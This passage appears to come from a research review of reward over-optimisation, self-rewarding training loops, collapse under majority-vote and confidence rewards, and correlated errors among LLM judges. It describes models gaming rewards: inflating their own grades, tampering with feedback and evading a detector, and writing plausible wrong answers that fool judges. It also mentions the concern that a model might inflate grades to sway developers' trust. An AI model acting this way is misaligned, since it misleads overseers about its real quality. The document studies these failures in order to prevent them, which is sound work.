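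The constants α and β are fitted to the data. Roughly, α reflects how much real quality the optimisation brings, and β how quickly it starts to do harm. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the formula for keeping the best answer, the gain peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers, and falls back to zero at d = 4, which means choosing from about 24 million. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the d at which it peaked.

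At first, writing better answers is a good way to raise the score. The later decline in quality looks like extremal Goodhart, because a grader learns from ordinary answers and is probably less accurate on the unusual ones that hard optimisation produces. If the grader's errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, quality would have risen more slowly but not fallen.

The researchers used data for up to 1,000 answers to choose the formula for keeping the best answer, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits preference training without a separate grader, with GPT-4 judging quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well,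 so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

More data about what people prefer postpones the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested a rule for the gain that a grader trained on M comparisons can support:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

K is the allowed KL divergence, or d², and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimisation brings no further real gain and risks a decline. Adding data raises this limit very slowly. To double the attainable gain, a developer would have to raise M to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

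These experiments used a fixed grader, whereas a self-grading model's judgement can change as it trains. The limit on information presumably still applies in some form. A model may know a lot about good answers before the loop starts, and training on its own grades can teach it to use that knowledge. But the grades add no new evidence about what people want, so this source of improvement should eventually run out.

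A common precaution is a KL penalty, which subtracts reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early and did not raise peak quality. Stopping at the peak avoids the decline, but the peak can't be identified from the internal score, so somebody has to measure true quality during training.

### Separating the grade from the reward

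The direct remedy is to open the loop by basing the reward on something other than the model's own grade. Ignoring the self-grade in one of Africa and Ting's conditions removed the inflation that the incentive had caused.

Developers often use self-grades because they have few outside checks, but Rentschler and Roberts found that a few may be enough. When they showed the grader the correct answer to 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, it declined only slightly. However, each of these questions had a single number as its correct answer, which essays don't have.

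Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, considered a harder case, in which the agent can interfere with every source of feedback. Normally an agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, so if that action tampers with the feedback, the agent learns to repeat it. Under *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one, asks a supervisor how good the other would be, and learns only from the supervisor's reply.

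Suppose an agent chooses between working and tampering with equal probability. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next feedback. In ordinary training, the agent gets a reward of 10 for tampering and 1 for working, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to the feedback on each. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work.

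The general proof follows the same reasoning. If tampering adds the same amount to the feedback no matter which action the agent asks about, that amount cancels out of the average update, because raising one action's probability always lowers the others'.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push around. These are their results for one task:

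| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent evaded the detector by moving each block a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from using the supervisor's approval. That approval already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise it one step at a time and has no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the tampering that remained, bringing it down to the rate for an agent that could gain nothing by tampering.

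Decoupled approval can't repair a loop in which the model writes its own grade. Its proof requires tampering to affect all feedback equally, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only the feedback about themselves. A model takes such an action when it writes full marks beside its answer. It can also praise its answer without grading it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers increasingly claimed to meet the marking criteria, and a separate judge could reward the claim.

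The method also needs accurate approval. In the experiments, a network trained on the true rewards supplied it over roughly 100 million steps. Human supervisors could not give nearly that much feedback, and they would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out. Uesato and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that doesn't tamper in training might tamper in new situations.

People can still use a model's own grade after removing it from the reward. Africa and Ting warn that a model that better understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether developers trust or release it, even if the grades never affect its training.

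## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

A model can reward itself without writing a grade, either by answering a question many times and treating its most frequent answer as correct, or by using its own confidence as the score. Researchers use these rewards where no answer key exists. Reinforcement learning on maths problems normally compares each final answer with a known one, but these are expensive to obtain for hard problems, and nobody has them for problems that experts can't solve.

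A *majority-vote reward* gives 1 to an answer that matches the model's most frequent answer and 0 to any other, on the assumption that a result reached by several different routes is more likely to be right. *Confidence rewards* use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) as it writes. *Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads those probabilities, and it is low when one token has most of the probability. An *entropy reward* is higher when entropy is lower.

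He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five such rewards. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a match with a known answer.)

| Reward | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most frequent one |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy across the tokens |
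| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all the tokens written |

All five create a closed loop, because the model can raise its score by becoming more confident or more uniform without becoming more accurate.

### One update, step by step

An update with a majority-vote reward works as follows:

1. The model writes many answers to the same question, for example 32.
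2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one.
3. Every answer that matches it receives a reward of 1, and the others receive 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

The next update starts from the changed model, which now agrees with itself slightly more often.

He and colleagues calculated where this leads by using a standard result about training with a KL penalty of strength β. If training ran to its optimum on fixed rewards, it would multiply the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Let p be the probability of the winning answer. Its reward is 1, and every other answer's reward is 0, so

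new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The rescaling cancels out of the odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

After k updates, the odds are e^(k/β) times their starting value, so p tends to 1 regardless of which answer is correct.

The argument assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which requires many samples when two answers are close. It also assumes that each update makes the winner more likely. Real updates are smaller than the formula's and may shrink as the model becomes confident. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, worked out the average update for a question with two possible answers and three samples. The push on the logarithm of the odds is proportional to

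F = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above one half, and it shrinks as p approaches 1. The model therefore approaches certainty more slowly than in the formula, but the limit is the same.

### Two questions, one right and one wrong

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on the first and 40% of the time on the second, so its more common answer to the second is wrong. Suppose also that the more common answer wins every vote and that each update doubles that answer's odds.

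| Updates | Mean reward | Accuracy on the first question | Accuracy on the second question | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The mean reward climbs from 0.6 to 1.0, but the mean accuracy never moves.

The same process can improve accuracy if the model's most common answer is usually right. With ten such questions, if the most common answer is right on seven, mean accuracy starts at 0.54 and approaches 0.7. The original model would also have scored 0.7 by taking a vote among its answers to each question. Training teaches it to give the winning answer in one attempt.

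Huang and colleagues call this effect *sharpening* in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). They define it as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it gives the highest self-reward. Sharpening improves the model's responses if the model has "hidden knowledge", meaning that its self-reward is correlated with quality but high-scoring responses are hard to find. Training then makes those responses more likely, so the model doesn't have to search for them each time it answers.

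He and colleagues looked for sharpening in single questions by training the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and only its confidence grew. In the other three, training changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse.

If training on one question didn't affect the model's answers to others, accuracy should level off near the original model's majority-vote accuracy. In long training runs on many questions, it often falls well below that level.

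### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of maths problems. They tested it on three other sets, from the AIME and AMC competitions. Whichever set it had trained on, the model's average test accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting value. For two of the training sets, this peak matched the best result of training with the correct answers.

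The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about three-quarters of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually reached. Then it fell, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

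He et al. found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B-Base when it was trained on about 17,000 DAPO problems. Majority-vote training initially matched or beat training with correct answers on three competition tests. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the correct answers both fell. The researchers varied four training settings for each of the five rewards. These changes affected how soon performance declined but rarely prevented the decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

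The form of the decline depended on the reward. Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers because each extra token lowers the product, so the model's answers became too brief. The two entropy rewards take an average over tokens, so the model could raise them by adding repetitive, predictable text. The decline was slower with majority vote and self-certainty.

The starting model mattered too. He and colleagues trained seven models from three families with settings that sped up the collapse. The models collapsed after 14 to 195 updates, and those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. The researchers therefore propose using the time to collapse as an efficient test of a model's potential. Measuring it requires an answer key, although they say it doesn't, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards agree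 with the correct answers.

Voting is harder to apply to code because two correct programs can look quite different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested only confidence and entropy rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems and measured its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent problems. With rewards from real tests of the code, the model reached 15.4% after 100 updates. With a token-level entropy reward, it did slightly better, peaking at 16.6% after 30 updates, but then declined. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% after 200 updates.

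Under all four rewards that Jin and colleagues tried, the model learned to stop reasoning. Its average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer by update 100, compared with about 5,300 when real tests determined the reward. The model's confidence rose for both right and wrong programs, so confidence became less useful for telling them apart.

Jin and colleagues also asked whether confidence rewards could replace the early part of ordinary training. They trained copies of the self-certainty model for 40 more updates with real tests. The copy from update 50 reached 15.1%, no better than training with tests from the start, and the copy from update 105 reached 12.0%. A late copy from training with token-level entropy recovered to 14.8%, so the damage isn't always permanent.

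### Why collapse depends on the number of questions

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random samples of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, using the same number of updates for each sample size. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

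They suggest that a model can memorise its most common answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. This describes the difference but doesn't explain why training on more problems should make the model's answers to different questions converge on one.

Ding's explanation is that questions share the model's weights. In his simplified model, every question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the log-odds of "yes" are

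z = u + λ × v

Here u is specific to one question, v is a leaning towards "yes" shared by all the questions, and λ is the strength of v's influence. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain format or number.

Suppose the model favours "yes" on half the questions and "no" on the other half. Their pushes on v cancel at first, until chance tips v slightly towards "yes". The model then becomes more confident on the "yes" questions and less confident on the "no" questions. The effect on v depends on F, which is largest when the favoured answer has a probability of about 79%. Below that point, greater confidence produces a stronger push, so the "yes" questions outweigh the "no" questions and the leaning grows. Above it, greater confidence produces a weaker push, so the leaning shrinks.

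Training on each question also strengthens that question's favourite answer through u, and if the favourite passes 79% in time, it helps to resist the shared leaning. But with N questions, each one gets only 1/N of the training, while v is trained by every question. A larger training set therefore gives the shared leaning more time to grow before the questions settle. If it grows enough to reverse the "no" questions, the model answers "yes" to everything.

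In Ding's simulations, collapse began at roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096 / F))

where F is the push at the starting confidence and 0.096 is its maximum. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, questions whose favourites start at 60% collapse once there are about 370 of them. With favourites at 70%, it takes about 1,900. If they start above 79%, a small leaning dies out however many questions there are.

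Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence that the direction causes collapse in that network. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. Adding a bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers balanced stopped the network from favouring one answer, but another shared pattern took over and accuracy still suffered. Nobody has yet shown that the same mechanism causes the collapse of the larger Qwen models.

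Small training sets are not always safe either. Jin and colleagues trained on 279 programming problems and still saw a decline, though a slower one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a worse case, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition. Nearly all the votes were wrong, and as agreement approached 100%, accuracy fell to zero. Sharpening on each problem separately would be enough to produce this result.

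### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

The same shared weights can also help. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the model's favourite answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model agree with itself on these answers, but its scores on two competition tests improved.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why a wrong vote has little effect unless many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction. Training adds up the changes suggested by all the questions in a batch and applies the total to the shared weights. In the paper's measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

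Correct rewards push the model in a shared direction because different problems call for some of the same skills, so their combined effect eventually grows in proportion to the number of questions. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of that number, like the typical distance from the starting point in a random walk. Four times as many questions would then double the total error but quadruple the useful signal.

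For random errors, the calculation is short. Suppose someone flips each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, with probability ε. The average reward becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε) × r

If rewards of 0 or 1 are flipped at random with probability ε, the expected reward is the original reward multiplied by 1 − 2ε, plus a constant ε. Training compares each answer with the average for its question, so the constant cancels. Flipping 30% of the rewards therefore leaves an update that, on average, points the same way but is 40% as large.

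Wilson and colleagues compared updates by their *cosine*, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposed ones. After correction for sampling noise, majority-vote updates had a cosine of about 1 with updates based on correct answers in all five models tested. The cosine also stayed at about 1 when the researchers flipped 20% of the correct rewards at random, but it fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones. With 31% flipped by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

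They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards for 20 updates. In the first batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 usable questions, and they estimated that the update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them. On a separate set of hard problems, the original model's majority vote was wrong on 66. After training, the vote was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed. These problems had almost no overlap with the training problems, so the improvement must have come through the shared weights.

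Rewards based on correct answers still produced a better model than rewards based on majority votes. On MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct-answer rewards. The full training runs used only a Qwen model, and earlier research found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some early gains may have little to do with how accurate the votes are.

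Ding's explanation is compatible with that of Wilson and colleagues if errors differ between questions early in training and align later. Wilson and colleagues studied 20 updates, whereas the decline that Shafayat and colleagues saw on DAPO began after several hundred. Over the nine updates for which Wilson and colleagues tracked errors, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than random steps would. But neither Ding nor Wilson and colleagues followed a large model from useful errors to collapse, so the link between the two explanations remains a hypothesis.

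### Filtering questions and correcting the reward

The simplest protection is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on different tests, and they could find that point with correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems.

Another option is to take the votes once, from the original model, and never update them. Shafayat and colleagues found that training this way was more stable than training with updated votes, and about as effective. But in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones yet produced much less of the update that correct answers would have given.

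Shafayat and colleagues also trained only on the third of the DAPO problems with the strongest majorities. Selecting problems this way needs no answer key, and it greatly delayed the collapse. Performance reached about the same level as training on the whole set with correct answers. The result fits Ding's theory, in which a shared leaning has less effect on questions the model answers confidently. The method doesn't protect against confident wrong answers.

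Filtering matters even more when a model writes its own questions. In *self-play*, a proposer invents tasks and a solver learns from them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reward from the *gate*, which decides which tasks enter the training data. A strict gate kept training stable under every reward tested, including one for the solver's agreement with itself, but no reward kept training stable without the gate.

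Pu and colleagues also found that when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, a proposer with access to correct answers brought on collapse faster than one without. They attribute this to the proposer's clean tasks, which gave the solver the quickest way to agree with itself on meaningless answers.

An ideal filter would remove the questions with wrong votes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested this by using the correct answers to give such questions almost no weight. Collapse became much less severe, though some runs without a KL penalty still tended to collapse. Developers who had all the correct answers could use them as the reward, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about what causes collapse than as a training method.

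Tan, Yuan and colleagues studied the reward errors themselves in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They measured the size of the errors, how closely the reward follows the model's own confidence, and whether errors mostly reward wrong answers or withhold reward from right ones. To separate these effects, they trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic, starting with correct rewards and deliberately corrupting them. Larger errors slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

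Majority voting often rewards wrong answers, which is the more harmful kind of error. In a test on MATH-500 problems, *TRUER* (2026) found that such rewards made up 82% of all reward errors late in training. Overall reward accuracy still looked high because most other wrong answers correctly received no reward.

A softer reward, equal to each answer's frequency instead of 1 or 0, could reduce the damage. In the two-question example, rewards based on the vote are all correct on the first question and all wrong on the second, so their average error is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. With frequency rewards, the average errors are 0.4 and 0.6. The softer reward reduces the error when the vote is wrong but increases it when the vote is right, and the average error over both questions is 0.5 either way.

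Tan and colleagues' method, RLER, combines the two kinds of reward and uses several models, which answer the same questions and pool their answers. The reward is close to an all-or-nothing vote when the pool is confident and closer to the frequencies when it is divided. RLER also trains on fewer copies of the leading answer when the models disagree. At the end, the researchers merge the models into one. RLER scored 6.2% higher than the best method that used a single model's self-reward and came within 3.6% of training with correct answers.

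Other methods look for better evidence inside a single model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model rewarded for matching its own majority vote could earn the reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. Its method instead rewards solutions whose intermediate steps already point to the final answer, which happens more often when the solution is correct. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% on MATH-500 when trained this way and 51.8% when trained with correct answers. *RESTRAIN* (2025) penalises unreliable votes and reports training without a sudden collapse.

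These results show that a better internal reward can recover most of the benefit of an answer key in some settings, but the reward might have become unreliable if the stable runs had continued. RLER depends less on any one model's confidence, but it will still reward a wrong answer if all its models favour it.

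## Does a second model as judge make the score independent?

Using a different model as the judge removes some errors, but it doesn't make the score independent. It's a common remedy because a model that grades its own answers tends to repeat its own mistakes. However, models from different companies accept many of the same wrong answers, and a system that learns to score well with one judge can also become better at misleading others.

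Zhou (2026) showed this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* by training Qwen3 models on their own verdicts and then giving the models' answers to judges from other families (groups of related models, usually from one developer).

### How a model learned to satisfy its own judge

The main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and school maths problems from GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones.

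To measure true accuracy, Zhou used a *hidden anchor*, a set of known answers that neither the model nor the judge saw. A program compared each final answer with the known one. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate (the share of answers it accepted) rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

Training added only 0.23 of the final 0.74 gap. The other 0.51 was there before training, when the judge accepted 72% of the answers but only 21% were right.

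Zhou also ran the same training with a reward for matching the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap hardly changed, so the added inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from the training method. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so the model had not simply learned to pad its answers. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

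The effect doesn't appear every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two runs, neither changed significantly.

### How large the gap can get

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers it rejects. The gap between pass rate and accuracy is therefore

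gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

In one of the three Qwen runs, the false-positive rate rose from 0.651 to 0.906, while the false-negative rate stayed near 0.035. Accuracy after training was 0.20, so the score exceeded accuracy by about 0.72 (0.8 × 0.906 − 0.2 × 0.035).

The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy, because a judge can't accept more than all of the answers. This bound holds for any judge, so it isn't evidence for a particular theory of how judges fail. It does show where a large gap is possible, and Zhou's results came close to the bound when accuracy was low:

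| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, school maths, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning by requiring a fixed reply format and switching off its reasoning mode. This kept accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to accept. When the model could reason normally, the gap nearly vanished because there were few wrong answers, although the judge still accepted 54% of them.

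A gap of 0.74 is therefore not typical of such a model on school maths, but low accuracy arises naturally on harder tasks. A smaller Qwen3 model, reasoning normally, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems. Even without training, the share of its own solutions that it judged correct was 0.275 higher than the share that were actually correct.

### Why outside judges accepted the same errors

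Zhou gave the 4B model's answers to other judges, none of which had taken part in the training. These are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

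All of the judges, including those from other companies, accepted more wrong answers after training. In its best run, the panel that required unanimity still passed 55% of wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama alone. Its average over three runs was 65%.

If the three judges had made mistakes independently, the panel would have passed 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92 of the wrong answers, or about 47%. Zhou's explanation for the difference is that a judge without an answer key responds mostly to how plausible an answer looks, and different judges find similar things plausible.

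For example, suppose half of all wrong answers look clumsy and half look plausible. Each of three judges accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the plausible ones, so each has a false-positive rate of 50%. Within each type, the judges err independently. A panel that passes an answer only if all three accept it will pass almost none of the clumsy ones and 73% of the plausible ones, or about 36% of all wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent across all wrong answers, the panel would pass only 12.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel passes 73% of them.

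A majority vote does worse, passing 50% before training and 97% after. The same reasoning applies to any rule under which an extra vote in favour can't turn acceptance into rejection. If greater plausibility makes every judge more likely to accept an answer, it makes the panel more likely to accept it too.

Using the panel as the reward did not help either. After Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

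### How much error an audit inherits

An audit by a second model can therefore repeat part of the first judge's error. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe this *shared error* with a simple linear model. The development judge's score is the true quality plus a bias b and some noise. The audit's score is the true quality plus λ × b and its own noise. λ (lambda) is 0 if the audit grader's errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, and 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way.

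If the audit's own noise averages zero for whatever system the loop selects, then

overstatement of the gain by the audit = λ × rise in b

Suppose training raises the judge's bias by 0.2 and λ is 0.5. The audit then overstates the gain by 0.1. If the true gain is 0.05, the judge shows a gain of 0.25 and the audit shows 0.15. Someone who trusts the audit will notice that the judge's score is inflated but will still think the gain is three times its true size.

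The two measured gains aren't enough to determine λ, because there are three unknowns: the true gain, the rise in bias and λ itself. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a program that checks answers. Zhou's hidden anchor is such a reference, and it allows a rough estimate for the run in the table above. The gap between pass rate and accuracy rose by about 0.21 for the model's own judge. Dividing each other judge's rise by 0.21 gives a λ of about 0.3 for Llama (a rise of 0.06), 0.6 for Gemma (0.13), 0.8 for Qwen3-14B (0.16) and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B (0.20).

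In this run, judges from other families inherited less of the added bias than larger models from the same family did. But λ differed by a factor of two between the two outside families, and it can change with the prompt or the task, so a judge's family is not enough to predict it.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

One reason to avoid self-judging is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own answers too highly compared with other models' answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for it in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a reply contains no commas or whether code passes a given test. They measured how often 12 models marked a failed criterion as met for their own answers and those of unrelated models.

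Most of the models were more lenient with their own code. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's, but this ratio compares small error rates, since 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On the instructions about format, 11 of the 12 models leaned towards their own answers, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

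Some apparent self-preference has another cause. A model tends to write wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and it may misjudge any answer to those questions, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

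The stated author of an answer can also affect a judge's score more than the actual author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text, so that style and quality could not affect the comparison. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told the source. Scores rose when a selection was labelled as the judge's own and fell when it was labelled as another's, even if the label was false.

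Removing names is a sensible precaution, and a different judge avoids any true self-preference that remains. But if most of the errors come from hard questions, a different judge helps only if different questions are hard for it.

### Errors shared across companies

Models often fail on the same questions, and even give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may only show that certain wrong options look plausible, but whatever the cause, a judge that would choose the same wrong option will accept it.

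They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

*Great Models Think Alike* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models, and all nine favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The evidence is correlational,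 since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

The effect of correlated errors on a panel can be expressed as a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, their average verdict is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. However many judges there are, this number stays below 1/r.

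Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Among frontier models, the average correlation was almost the same for pairs from one company (0.40, for Google's Gemini models) as for pairs from different companies (0.42).

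Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

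*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one model was right on any given question 98.4% of the time. The best single model scored 90.5%. But developers without an answer key can't tell which model is best, and Kohli acknowledges that panels usually beat the average judge.

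### When a judge from another family helps

The strongest evidence in favour of outside judges comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They considered a system that keeps writing answers until a judge accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the final answer equals the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. The benefit of the judge is therefore

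gain = precision − original accuracy

Suppose a model is right half the time and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 right ones and 20 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is therefore 69%, a gain of 19 points over the model's 50%. If the judge accepted only 20% of wrong answers, the gain would be 32 points.

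Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when a model judged itself. Judges accepted more of a system's wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to that system's. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while answering. Judging helped more on maths and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be easier than finding one, than on factual questions, where the judge has to know the answer.

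These results are compatible with Zhou's because Lu and colleagues did not train the systems to satisfy the judges. By their formula, the gain from the Llama judge in Zhou's experiment would have been about 8 points before training but only 2 afterwards. An outside judge that is useful for filtering answers can become much less useful once a system has trained on similar verdicts.

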